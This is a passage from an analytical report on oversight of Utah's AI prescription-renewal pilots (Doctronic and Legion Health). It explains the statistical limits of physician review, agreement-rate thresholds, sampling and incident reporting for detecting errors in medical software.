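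The other company, Legion Health, runs a psychiatry clinic. Its AI renews only maintenance medicines such as antidepressants and passes the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. A summary from the Utah Department of Commerce gives the agreement rates Legion must reach, meaning the share of the AI's decisions that a human reviewer endorses.

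| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| **Medicines** | 192 at first, then about 190 | Psychiatric maintenance medicines |
| **Review before sending** | First 250 patients in total, later changed to the first 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests |
| **Review after sending** | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| **Later sampling** | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |
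| **Required agreement rate** | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98% for the first 250, over 99% for the next 1,000 |

Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reported in January that Doctronic's first limit was 250 per drug class, but the signed agreement set it at 250 patients in total. The state later changed the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and removed two medicines, the painkiller ingredient butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. If the state's groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance, 250 for each class.

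The state's office also says that an AI tool must ordinarily reach a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring. Doctronic's signed agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no required rate. The state must still approve the move to the second phase, but outsiders can't judge from the document whether Doctronic is ready for it.

### The medical board's objection

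In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it started. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the department also said the board's concerns were "rooted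 in misperceptions".

The reply was a reasonable defence of the first phase, when a physician could still stop a bad renewal. It did not settle how much evidence the state needs before physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, which is when the board's objection matters most.

Other doctors were divided. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, called the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called it a flawed regulatory playbook. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Bressman and other critics told the Associated Press they did not oppose AI prescribing but wanted it to meet standards like those for human doctors (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*,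 2026). Doctronic's executives would not tell the AP whether they had sought permission from the FDA, which may also have authority over such software.

The board and the state have since formed a joint working group. Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement's original term ended in October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to extend it.

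### What Doctronic's physicians found

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. When one questioned a renewal the AI had recommended, a second physician also reviewed it. Fierce Healthcare gives the results as percentages, which would work out as follows for 1,000 requests.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
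| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal | 22 |
| **AI did not recommend renewal** | **280** |
| Physician agreed | 193 |
| Physician thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two agreed with 97%. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had reviewed every recommended renewal and also questioned 9%, including the 3% that neither accepted, both physicians would have accepted only 85%. The agreement rate for the same AI decisions could therefore be 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether it counts renewals accepted by both physicians, by the first, or by at least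 one.

Even 97% is below the 98% that Legion must exceed. The comparison is a little unfair to Doctronic because it handles a much wider range of medicines, and the summary of Legion's terms does not explain how to count second opinions. But it shows how much depends on whether an agreement sets a threshold and how it defines that threshold.

Doctronic's original proposal to the state cited a higher figure, from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study is weak evidence about renewals because Doctronic's two founders co-wrote it and it tested the choice of treatment for new complaints.

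Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises later figures, which Doctronic gave the state and KUER published on 22 October. From January to September, patients made 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter at most. This may be consistent with the earlier figure of 72%, because the 2,317 may include requests that patients abandoned partway or that were for medicines not on the list, whereas the 72% probably covers only requests that reached a decision.

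Physicians flagged safety concerns in 13 of the reviewed renewals, where both reviewers disagreed with the AI. Doctronic reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state.

If "completed" means that the AI's renewal went through, at most two medication groups could have reached 250 prescriptions by the end of September. Most of the medicines on the list were probably still far from the second phase.

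### A high agreement rate can hide more errors

A reviewer can disagree with a correct decision or agree with a wrong one, so the agreement rate depends on both how accurate the AI is and how critical the reviewers are. Suppose two companies each have physicians review 1,000 renewals, and an outside expert later determines which renewals were wrong.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong renewals** | 10 | 30 |
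| **Wrong renewals the physicians reject** | 6 | 3 |
| **Right renewals the physicians reject** | 30 | 10 |
| **Agreement rate** | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| **Wrong renewals the physicians approve** | 4 | 27 |

Company B's AI makes three times as many errors, and its physicians miss almost seven times as many. Yet its agreement rate is higher, and only company B would pass a 98% threshold. A company whose own physicians review the AI's decisions can reach such a threshold more easily if they become less critical, even if nobody intends this.

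The state has tried to consider risk as well as the percentage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic rated the danger in each case where its AI and its clinicians disagreed. About three months after the launch, the ratings ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The ratings are useful because many disagreements are harmless, but they don't cover errors that the physicians approved.

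The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Matching the agreement rate between clinicians is a fairer standard than 100% agreement, since doctors often differ over what is best for a patient. But two doctors may disagree about many kinds of patient because one is a little stricter, while an AI with the same agreement rate could be wrong every time for patients with kidney failure.

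Having two reviewers check the same decisions separately makes it possible to estimate how many errors they both miss. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first found, so the second reviewer probably finds about half of all errors. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they found 16, which leaves about 4 that neither noticed.

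This estimate assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. If both tend to miss the same errors, the true total is higher than the estimate. The method also requires the second reviewer to read every decision or a random sample, but in Doctronic's results the second reviewer read only the disputed ones.

### What 250 reviews without an error can show

Suppose expert reviewers check *n* decisions and find no errors. If every decision has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5%:

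(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The upper bound is 1.2% after 250 error-free reviews and 0.3% after 1,000. After 250 error-free reviews, the true error rate could be zero, but it could also plausibly be 1%, or 1,000 wrong renewals in every 100,000.

The same formula gives the chance that a review will include at least one rare error. The next table assumes that the AI is wrong in 1 case per 1,000. The last column also assumes that reviewers notice 60% of the errors in the cases they review, which is higher than the 55% (24 of 44) that emergency doctors corrected in their AI-written drafts.

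| Decisions reviewed | Chance that at least one is wrong | Chance that reviewers notice one |
|---|---|---|
| **250** | 22% | 14% |
| **1,000** | 63% | 45% |
| **1,250** | 71% | 53% |
| **3,000** | 95% | 83% |
| **5,000** | 99% | 95% |

Two phases totaling 1,250 reviews would therefore have only about an even chance of revealing this error. For a 95% chance, people would need to review about 3,000 decisions if they noticed every error, or 5,000 if they noticed 60%. An error ten times rarer would require ten times as many reviews. Missed errors also raise the upper bound on the error rate. If reviewers notice only 60% of errors and find none in 250 reviews, the upper bound is 2% instead of 1.2%.

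Doctronic's physicians found problems, so the rule of 3/*n* doesn't apply to their results. If the 13 renewals that both physicians rejected on safety grounds came from 600 reviewed renewals, the rate would be 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.7%. A physician's objection doesn't prove the renewal was wrong, and in the first phase it should have stopped the medicine from being sent. But that rate would matter a great deal if the AI sent renewals by itself.

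Small reviews detect common errors much better than rare ones. To exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of passing that test. It would then almost certainly fail the next one, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests. Starting with 250 requests also limits the damage, because physicians see the worst systems' mistakes before patients receive the medicines.

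Comparing the AI with ordinary care requires more cases than either pilot's first two phases include. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that busy clinics often approve refills from a queue, with little attention to each patient's recent results, which is a fair argument against demanding perfection from the AI. If, for example, clinics wrongly renewed 1% of prescriptions and the AI 0.5%, a trial would need about 4,700 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if its reviewers noticed every error.

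### A fault that affects one drug combination

The formula assumes that every decision is equally likely to be wrong, which is often false for software. Doctronic's list includes sildenafil, which treats erectile dysfunction, and nitroglycerin, which treats chest pain. Together they can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Suppose a coding fault made the AI overlook nitroglycerin whenever a patient asked for sildenafil, and 1 request in 2,000 came from someone taking both.

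Suppose an AI approves a dangerous renewal for every patient who takes a particular pair of drugs, and these patients make 0.05% of all requests. A review of 1,250 random requests would have only a 46% chance of including one of these patients. The overall error rate would be 0.05%, well below the upper bound that could be set after 1,250 reviews with no errors. After 200,000 requests, about 100 patients would have received a dangerous renewal.

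Utah's requirement of 250 reviews per group makes a fault like this much easier to find. If men's health medicines make up 5% of all requests, the same patients account for 1 in 100 of that group's requests, and 250 reviews would have a 92% chance of including at least one from these patients. The benefit is smaller in a large group. The agreement's cardiovascular class has about 40 medicines, so 250 reviews would cover each one only about six times on average.

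About 190 medicines can be paired in nearly 18,000 ways, far more than any first phase could cover. Most pairs are harmless, and pharmacists already know many of the dangerous ones, so a tester could create a fictitious patient for each known dangerous pair, as Leapfrog does for hospitals. A single test would reveal a fault that occurs every time. If the AI gave the dangerous answer only one time in ten, the tester would need to run the same case 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

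Repeat customers can also reduce the number of independent cases. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If 250 prescriptions come from 100 patients, and the errors arise from something the AI doesn't know about a patient, the evidence is closer to 100 independent cases, and the upper bound would be about 3% instead of 1.2%. Doctronic's original agreement counted patients, but the revised rule counts prescriptions, so the new total of 250 may represent fewer people.

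### When the software changes after the review

A review is evidence about the version of the software that people reviewed. Doctronic's agreement describes regular updates to its clinical guidelines and safety limits, and the use of patients' outcomes to train the AI. These changes may well improve the system, but the agreement does not require physicians to restart the count of reviews after a change. If the company made a major change after 200 of the 250 reviews, only the last 50 would cover the new version. Even if all 50 were error-free, the upper bound on that version's error rate would be about 6%.

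In the first results, physicians thought that 31% of the AI's refusals were too cautious, and Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. This would help patients who currently wait unnecessarily for a doctor, but the newly approved cases would be the borderline ones.

Of the 280 refusals per 1,000 requests in the earlier table, physicians considered 87 too cautious and 193 correct. If an update approved all 87 but also approved 5% of the 193, it would add about 10 wrong approvals per 1,000 requests. Reviews of the old version's approvals would give no information about these cases, because the old version had refused them.

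After a small correction, Doctronic could run the old and new versions on the same stored requests and have physicians review every decision that changed, rather than repeat the entire first phase. In this example, physicians would read about 97 changed decisions per 1,000 requests. These would include the 10 new errors, though physicians would still have to recognise them. Some kinds of patient may be missing from the stored requests, so physicians would also need to review some new cases.

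### When the reviewer lacks the same information as the AI

More reviews do not help detect a type of error that reviewers cannot recognise. In Doctronic's results, physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient didn't mention a recent kidney test, the AI and the physician could both approve a dose that was no longer safe, and the case would count as agreement.

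According to the state's memorandum, Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received but doesn't reliably include blood tests, new diagnoses or doctors' notes. A prescription may still look active even though a hospital stopped the medicine last week. In a JAMA Internal Medicine article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues write that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

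Physicians sometimes notice such gaps. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that physicians who did not accept a renewal at first wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They are more likely to ask when something about the case suggests a result is missing, but they have little reason to ask when a patient feels well and takes a common tablet.

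The state considered requiring access to patients' full records but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or have a free video visit. One reason was the serious concern that a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. The state's other main reason, that the list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, is weaker because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set with blood tests. The same memorandum also proposes a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

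Utah could measure this problem without requiring full records from everyone. Suppose 1% of renewals are wrong because of a test result that neither the AI nor the physician can see. Reviewing 10,000 renewals with the usual information would reveal none of these errors. If the state obtained full records for 300 randomly chosen patients who agreed to share them, reviewers would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, provided they recognised it. Patients with no regular doctor might have no such records, so some of them would need a new blood test instead.

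Doctronic also plans to have a language model judge every conversation between a patient and its AI. This could find problems that people reviewing a small sample would miss, such as the AI repeatedly failing to ask about allergies. But if the language model is given only the conversation, it won't detect the missing kidney test either.

### Random and targeted sampling

Under Doctronic's original agreement, review falls to between 5% and 10% of renewals each month after the first 1,250 patients. If physicians sample a share *f* of renewals and notice a share *s* of the errors in them, they have an *f* × *s* chance of noticing each wrong renewal. On average, the AI will make 1/(*f* × *s*) wrong renewals by the time they notice the first. If reviewers notice 60% of errors, that average is about 33 with a 5% sample, about 17 with a 10% sample, and fewer than two if they review every renewal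 after it is sent.

Those averages are the same for common and rare errors, but a rare error takes longer to reach them. At 1 error per 1,000 renewals, it would take about 33,000 renewals to produce 33 wrong ones. The reviewer who finds the first one might also treat it as a one-off mistake, as the doctors in Rhode Island did when they corrected individual prescriptions. To prevent that, the company would have to search its logs for similar cases whenever a reviewer finds a serious error.

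A percentage is also a poor way to set sample size when few people use a service. From January to September, Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 67 renewals a month on average, so a 10% sample would average fewer than seven a month. At that pace, reviewing 3,000 renewals would take more than 35 years. Requiring a minimum number of reviews each month would avoid this.

Targeted sampling focuses on patients for whom errors are more likely or more dangerous. Suppose an AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, 500 of them for high-risk patients, such as those taking blood thinners. If it gets 2% of the high-risk renewals and 0.1% of the others wrong, it makes about 10 errors in the high-risk group and 9 or 10 in the rest. If physicians have time to review 500 renewals, a random sample would include about one error, while the high-risk group would include about 10.

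The state's memorandum proposes targeted checks along these lines. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and the case would go to a physician if any answer was worrying. Patients would also need a physician visit after about 90 days, regular reviews after that and current blood tests on file. These checks are particularly valuable because they add information that another physician reading the same conversation would not have.

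Doctronic's agreement includes a quarterly analysis of cases that the AI passed to a doctor. This analysis can show whether the AI refuses too often, but it is unlikely to find dangerous approvals, because cases that the AI approved without involving a doctor would not be in the sample.

A targeted sample can also mislead people who treat its error rate as the rate for all patients. In the example above, the high-risk sample has an error rate of 2%, but the rate over all 10,000 renewals is about 0.2%. To estimate the overall rate, the physicians would also have to review some of the other renewals. They could review 400 high-risk renewals and 100 of the others, then weight each group's error rate by its share of all renewals. With only 100 reviews, the estimate for the second group would be very uncertain.

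Targeted review also depends on knowing where faults are likely. The Brigham's reminder to test children for lead failed only for two-year-olds, and reviewers choosing high-risk patients would have had no reason to pick that age group. Part of any sample therefore has to be random.

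## Can incident reports and pharmacovigilance reveal a software fault?

A reviewer who samples decisions at one company may see a fault once and take it for an isolated mistake. A regulator receives reports from a whole country, so it could in principle connect cases that look unrelated to the people handling them. Much of this work is pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of reports of harm from medicines already on the market. Pharmacovigilance is good at discovering new side effects but poorly suited to detecting software faults, because the reports rarely identify the software and the harm usually looks like a known side effect.

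### From a patient to a database

Imagine a woman who should take 0.5 mg of warfarin a day but receives 5 mg tablets because of a faulty code mapping. Two weeks later she is in an emergency department with a bleeding stomach. Her case can help to reveal the fault only if several things happen:

1. A doctor suspects that warfarin caused the bleeding.
2. Someone decides to report it, even though bleeding is the drug's best-known side effect.
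3. That person chooses whether to report a drug reaction, a device problem or a hospital incident.
4. The report includes enough detail to point to the software.
5. An analyst notices that it resembles other reports.

In the United States, the doctor could report the bleeding on a voluntary form. The FDA's instructions list fields for the drug's name, strength, manufacturer, lot number and dose, but none for the software that handled the prescription. For an overdose, the reporter enters the amount the patient took, not the amount prescribed. The report would therefore describe a patient taking 5 mg of warfarin a day who had stomach bleeding, a common complication at that ordinary dose.

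A doctor who suspected the software could say so in the free-text description, where the FDA asks what contributed to a medication error. But the instructions tell reporters not to name the institution there. Reporters give their address elsewhere on the form, and the FDA does not release it to the public, so outside researchers can't use it to discover that 40 similar reports came from hospitals with the same software.

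These reports went into a database called FAERS until March 2026, when the FDA replaced it with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The FDA had previously processed about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, covering products from vaccines to animal food. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the launch did not change what companies have to report. Analysts may see a cluster of cases sooner, but each report still contains the same kinds of information as before.

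A device report is more useful than a drug report for tracing a fault. The FDA's form for mandatory device reports has fields for the device's brand, model, lot number, serial number and unique identifier, along with codes for the type of problem. It has no separate field for the software version, although a standalone program's identifier can include one. The FDA also allows patients affected by the same device to be linked in one report, whereas each patient needs a separate drug report. If a fault gave 500 people the wrong dose, there might be nothing to connect the 500 drug reports.

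Device reports go into a database called MAUDE, which was due to join AEMS by the end of May 2026. To report a fault this way, a doctor must first suspect the prescribing software, and some of this software is not legally a medical device.

Britain has the same difficulty. Its Yellow Card scheme collects reports of both side effects and device problems. In January 2023, MHRA's *Electronic Prescribing and Medicines Administration Systems* announced a separate Yellow Card form for software and asked staff to watch for dosing errors in particular. It said that hospital prescribing systems were likely to be medical devices and that staff should report incidents involving them. But not every system is a medical device, so a nurse who sees a suspicious dose on the screen may not know whether the form applies.

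Hospitals also collect their own incident reports, which cover all kinds of mistakes. In England, these go to a national service that receives about 3 million records a year, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. The service has categories for problems with software, hardware, data, automation and AI. But HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 report from HSIB's successor, found that formal reporting did not reliably capture safety problems with prescribing software. Staff relied on informal networks to share them, so a warning might not reach another hospital with the same product.

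| Report | What it covers | How it can identify the software |
|---|---|---|
| **US drug report (FAERS, now AEMS)** | Side effects and medication errors | Free text only |
| **US device report (MAUDE)** | Device problems | Brand, model, lot, serial number and unique identifier, but no separate version field |
| **Yellow Card** | Side effects and device problems | Separate form for software that counts as a medical device |
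| **English incident report** | Anything that harmed or could have harmed a patient | Category for digital technology |

### Looking for an unusual pair

US law requires the FDA to screen its drug reports and publish possible new risks, as FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains. Nobody could find patterns in millions of reports by reading them, so analysts use disproportionality analysis. They check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports, starting with four counts:

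| | The reaction | Any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| **The drug** | *a* | *b* |
| **All other drugs** | *c* | *d* |

The most easily understood measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)]

A PRR of 1 means that the reaction makes up the same share of reports for the drug as for other drugs. A common rule is to investigate when the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the reaction with the drug, and a statistical test shows that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

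The method works well for detecting a new side effect. If 10 of a new drug's 500 reports (2%) describe liver failure, compared with 0.1% of reports for other drugs, the PRR is 20. Those ten reports are enough to start an investigation. The calculation compares reports only with other reports, so nobody needs to know how many people took the drug.

A dosing fault usually produces a reaction that is already known for that drug. Too much warfarin causes bleeding, too much insulin causes low blood sugar, and too much of an opioid slows breathing. Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 warfarin reports (20%) describe bleeding, compared with 2% of reports for other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is already 10, and the label already warns of bleeding. If a fault adds 40 reports of bleeding, the PRR rises only to 10.3, so an analyst sees almost the same strong signal as before.

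Analysts can also look for reports of errors rather than reactions. FDA's drug database includes medication errors, which staff code with terms from a standard medical dictionary. A sudden increase in reports that pair warfarin with a wrong dose would be suspicious. However, this works only if the people who report cases know that the dose was wrong, and the woman's doctor saw an ordinary 5 mg tablet.

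### A fault in 2% of hospitals

The lack of a software name in the reports matters more than the formula. For example, a country might receive 1,000 reports of bleeding with a drug in an ordinary year, 20 of them from hospitals that run a particular product and treat 2% of the drug's users. If a fault in that product tripled bleeding among those patients, reports from these hospitals should rise to 60 and the national total to 1,040.

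| Reports of bleeding | Usual number | Expected with the fault | How often chance alone gives at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole country** | 1,000 | 1,040 | About one year in ten |
| **Hospitals with the faulty product** | 20 | 60 | Practically never |

If reports arrive independently, the national total has a standard deviation of about 32, so 40 extra reports would not stand out. They would stand out clearly in the total for the affected hospitals, where the standard deviation is about 4.5. Real totals vary more than this because prescribing habits and publicity change from year to year, which makes the national increase even harder to notice.

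If every report named the software, an analyst could use the same ratio to compare products. Suppose the drug has 5,000 reports in an ordinary year, 100 of them from the affected hospitals. The fault raises those hospitals' total to 140, and 60 of these reports, or 43%, describe bleeding. At other hospitals the share is 20%, or 980 of 4,900. The PRR for bleeding, comparing this product with others, is 2.1, just high enough for an investigation under the common rule.

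Knowing the hospital but not its software would help the analyst much less. If the country has 500 hospitals of equal size, an unaffected hospital might send about two reports of bleeding a year and each of the ten affected hospitals about six. By chance, about eight of the 490 unaffected hospitals will also send six or more. A list of every hospital with six or more reports would contain about 14 hospitals, more than half of them unaffected. The pattern becomes obvious only when someone adds a column showing which software each hospital uses.

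The software version each hospital uses also matters. If only the latest update contains the fault and half of the product's hospitals have installed it, combining data from all the hospitals makes the increase look half as large. An analyst who knows the version can also check whether bleeding increased when each hospital installed the update, which would be much better evidence than an increase alone.

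### The reports nobody files

Staff report only some of the harm that occurs, and the share they report can change, although the example so far has assumed a steady rate. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* warns that incident systems cannot provide the true number of safety events, since they count only what people record.

Staff cannot report a mistake they never noticed. In the paper charts that Westbrook and colleagues studied, staff noticed 9% of prescribing errors. If they report one in ten of the errors they notice, fewer than 1% of all prescribing errors will reach any database.

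If every hospital files only a tenth as many reports as in the example, the expected total from the affected hospitals rises from two to six, which is no clearer than the earlier increase at a single hospital. An analyst who checks 100 combinations of drug and software, each with two expected reports, should find one or two with at least six by chance. The real fault could also fail to stand out, because when six reports are expected, there is a 15% chance of receiving three or fewer.

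Uneven reporting can cause even more trouble. If doctors at the affected hospitals come to regard the bleeding as normal and report it a third as often, 60 reports become 20 and the signal disappears. Conversely, publicity such as a news story about one product could double its reports without any change in its safety. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of MAUDE reports, lists this "stimulated reporting" among the database's weaknesses.

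In *AI use in diagnostic care*, the American patient safety nonprofit ECRI ranks failure to recognise and report harm fifth among the main patient safety concerns for 2026. ECRI blames overly complex reporting systems and workplaces where staff do not feel safe speaking up (TechTarget, 2026). A nurse who expects criticism for giving a wrong dose has a good reason not to report that the software displayed that dose.

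Some staff also see no reason to report a mistake they have corrected. A GP commented under Pulse's article *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* that doctors do not report slips they correct in their own first drafts, and asked why AI drafts should be different. Around August 2025, the MHRA searched the Yellow Card database and found no reports about AI scribes, although Healthwatch England has since found wrong drug names and diagnoses in notes drafted by these tools.

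A doctor's slip usually affects one note, but an AI scribe that confuses two drug names may make the same error in thousands of surgeries. Corrected drafts are the safest opportunity to discover this, because nobody has yet taken the wrong medicine.

### Harm from a treatment the patient never had

Drug reports are a particularly poor way to find missed treatment. If a patient has a heart attack because faulty software underestimated their risk and nobody offered a statin, there is no drug to report. The doctor who treats the patient is unlikely to know that the risk score was wrong. Even if thousands of patients missed treatment, FAERS might receive no reports of it.

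When a software safety check is missing, doctors may report the resulting harm only as a side effect of the drug. If a Brigham patient on amiodarone had developed serious thyroid disease after the thyroid reminder stopped appearing, a doctor might have reported amiodarone as the suspected cause. That report would have been correct, but it would have been one of many about a known side effect, and nothing in it would have shown that the reminder was missing.

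MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* states that serious incidents with medical software most often cause indirect harm, including harm from an action not taken. A manufacturer may therefore have to report a missing warning, but someone must first notice that it was missing. The veteran who stopped receiving prednisone was unusual because he or she knew which medicine was absent and could prove it.

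### What happened when Pennsylvania asked about software

In April 2015, Pennsylvania added a question to its incident form asking whether health IT had caused or contributed to the event. Lawes and Grissinger (2017), in *Medication Errors Attributed to Health Information Technology*, analysed the 889 medication errors for which hospitals answered yes between January and June 2016. Of these, 615 reached the patient and eight caused harm.

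The question made these reports easy to find, but most of them seem to describe how people used the software, not a fault inside it. In one, someone entered a patient's weight as 148 kg instead of 46 kg, and the patient received a dose of enoxaparin based on the wrong weight. In another, a patient's home medicines list showed 810 aspirin tablets a day, so a doctor ordered 65,610 mg and overrode the maximum-dose warnings. A pharmacist had the order corrected to 81 mg.

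Only 26 reports mentioned that no alert had appeared. In one, a patient received oral paracetamol about an hour after an intravenous dose, and the reporter noted that the computer had given no warning. The most common named type of error was a missed dose, with 123 reports. This does not mean that the system is good at capturing missing treatment, because a missing medicine leaves a gap in the chart only if someone ordered it.

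Hospitals could select the kind of system involved, such as the ordering or pharmacy system, but the descriptions did not always include the make or model, so an analyst could not reliably count reports by product. The quarterly number of reports rose 45% during 2015, from 274 to 397, but this was the question's first year and hospitals were still getting used to it, so the increase is poor evidence that software became more dangerous.

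Analysts might need very few reports if the descriptions were better. In the Lifespan case, three reports that named the software and described the letters missing from prescriptions would have been better evidence of a shared cause than hundreds of reports of chest pain, even if none of the three patients had been harmed.

### Reports about AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from MAUDE, where reports name the product. The reports dated from 2010 to 2023 and were linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. This does not show that these two were the most dangerous, since MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, and their manufacturers may have been more careful about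 reporting.

The reports lacked much of what an investigator would need. All 943 were missing the location of the event, 32% were missing the date, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. About 90% of device reports in general also lacked the location, so that gap is not specific to AI. The classification could also be misleading, since both reports filed as deaths described deaths that the reporters did not attribute to the device.

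Babic and colleagues also identify a problem that better reporting forms would not solve. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. The prediction could have been reasonable for any one of the other 70, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of no disease. The error is visible only across the whole group, so a doctor treating one patient would have no malfunction to report.

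Recalls suggest that manufacturers often learn of problems in ways other than incident reports. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. For 22 of the 43, they found no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched, though they matched devices by name and may have missed some reports.

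Reports were still informative, since 21 of the 77 devices with a report or notice (27%) had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of the rest. Part of that difference may exist because a recall can prompt reports, and European safety notices often announce the same corrective action. The figures therefore cannot show how many recalls began with a report.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) linked 182 recalls to 60 of 950 AI devices, according to MedTech Dive's summary. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation, and diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. All these studies are only indirect evidence about software that chooses medicines, because the devices they cover do many different jobs, and most of those in Ren and colleagues' sample were for radiology.

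### ECRI's new reporting route

In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors involving AI. Staff can now report a wrong or unsafe output from an AI tool, whether or not it reached a patient. The network has collected reports of device problems since 1972. It is free and confidential, and ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found.

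Reporting to ECRI avoids two of the weaknesses of drug reports, because the reporter starts with the AI tool instead of a drug and a reaction, and an investigator can ask for missing details such as the tool's version. ECRI can also warn hospitals, manufacturers and regulators if it finds a hazard. But reporting is voluntary and depends on someone suspecting the AI.

In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small and informal to give a rate for hospitals in general, but it shows that people whose job is to know about such errors can be unsure whether they have seen one.

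### Searching records instead of waiting for reports

Active surveillance avoids much of the under-reporting problem because analysts regularly search health records or insurance claims for worrying outcomes, whether or not anyone has reported them. The FDA's Sentinel system already does this for drugs and vaccines.

If doctors in the earlier example report one bleed in 20, the 1,000 national reports represent 20,000 bleeds. Records from the affected hospitals would show an increase from 400 to 1,200. The national total would rise by 4%, to 20,800. That increase is too large to blame on chance, but a new guideline or an ageing population could easily explain it. Analysts therefore still need to compare software products, which requires a list of the software and versions each hospital uses, with installation dates.

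These searches can also find missing treatment. An analyst could calculate what share of patients on amiodarone had a thyroid test in the past year and compare hospitals or software products. At the Brigham, this would have shown a drop in testing among new patients, even though no doctor complained. Counting alerts inside the hospital might reveal the fault sooner, but a search of test results measures what happened to patients. It also works if the alert was faulty from its first day.

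However, the records must not contain the same fault. If a mapping error has changed a diagnosis code, a search for that diagnosis will omit the patients it affected. Combining sources helps. In the warfarin case, the doctor's order was for 0.5 mg, but the insurance claim shows that the pharmacy supplied 5 mg tablets. A computer could compare the two records for every patient, so detection would not depend on a patient bleeding first.

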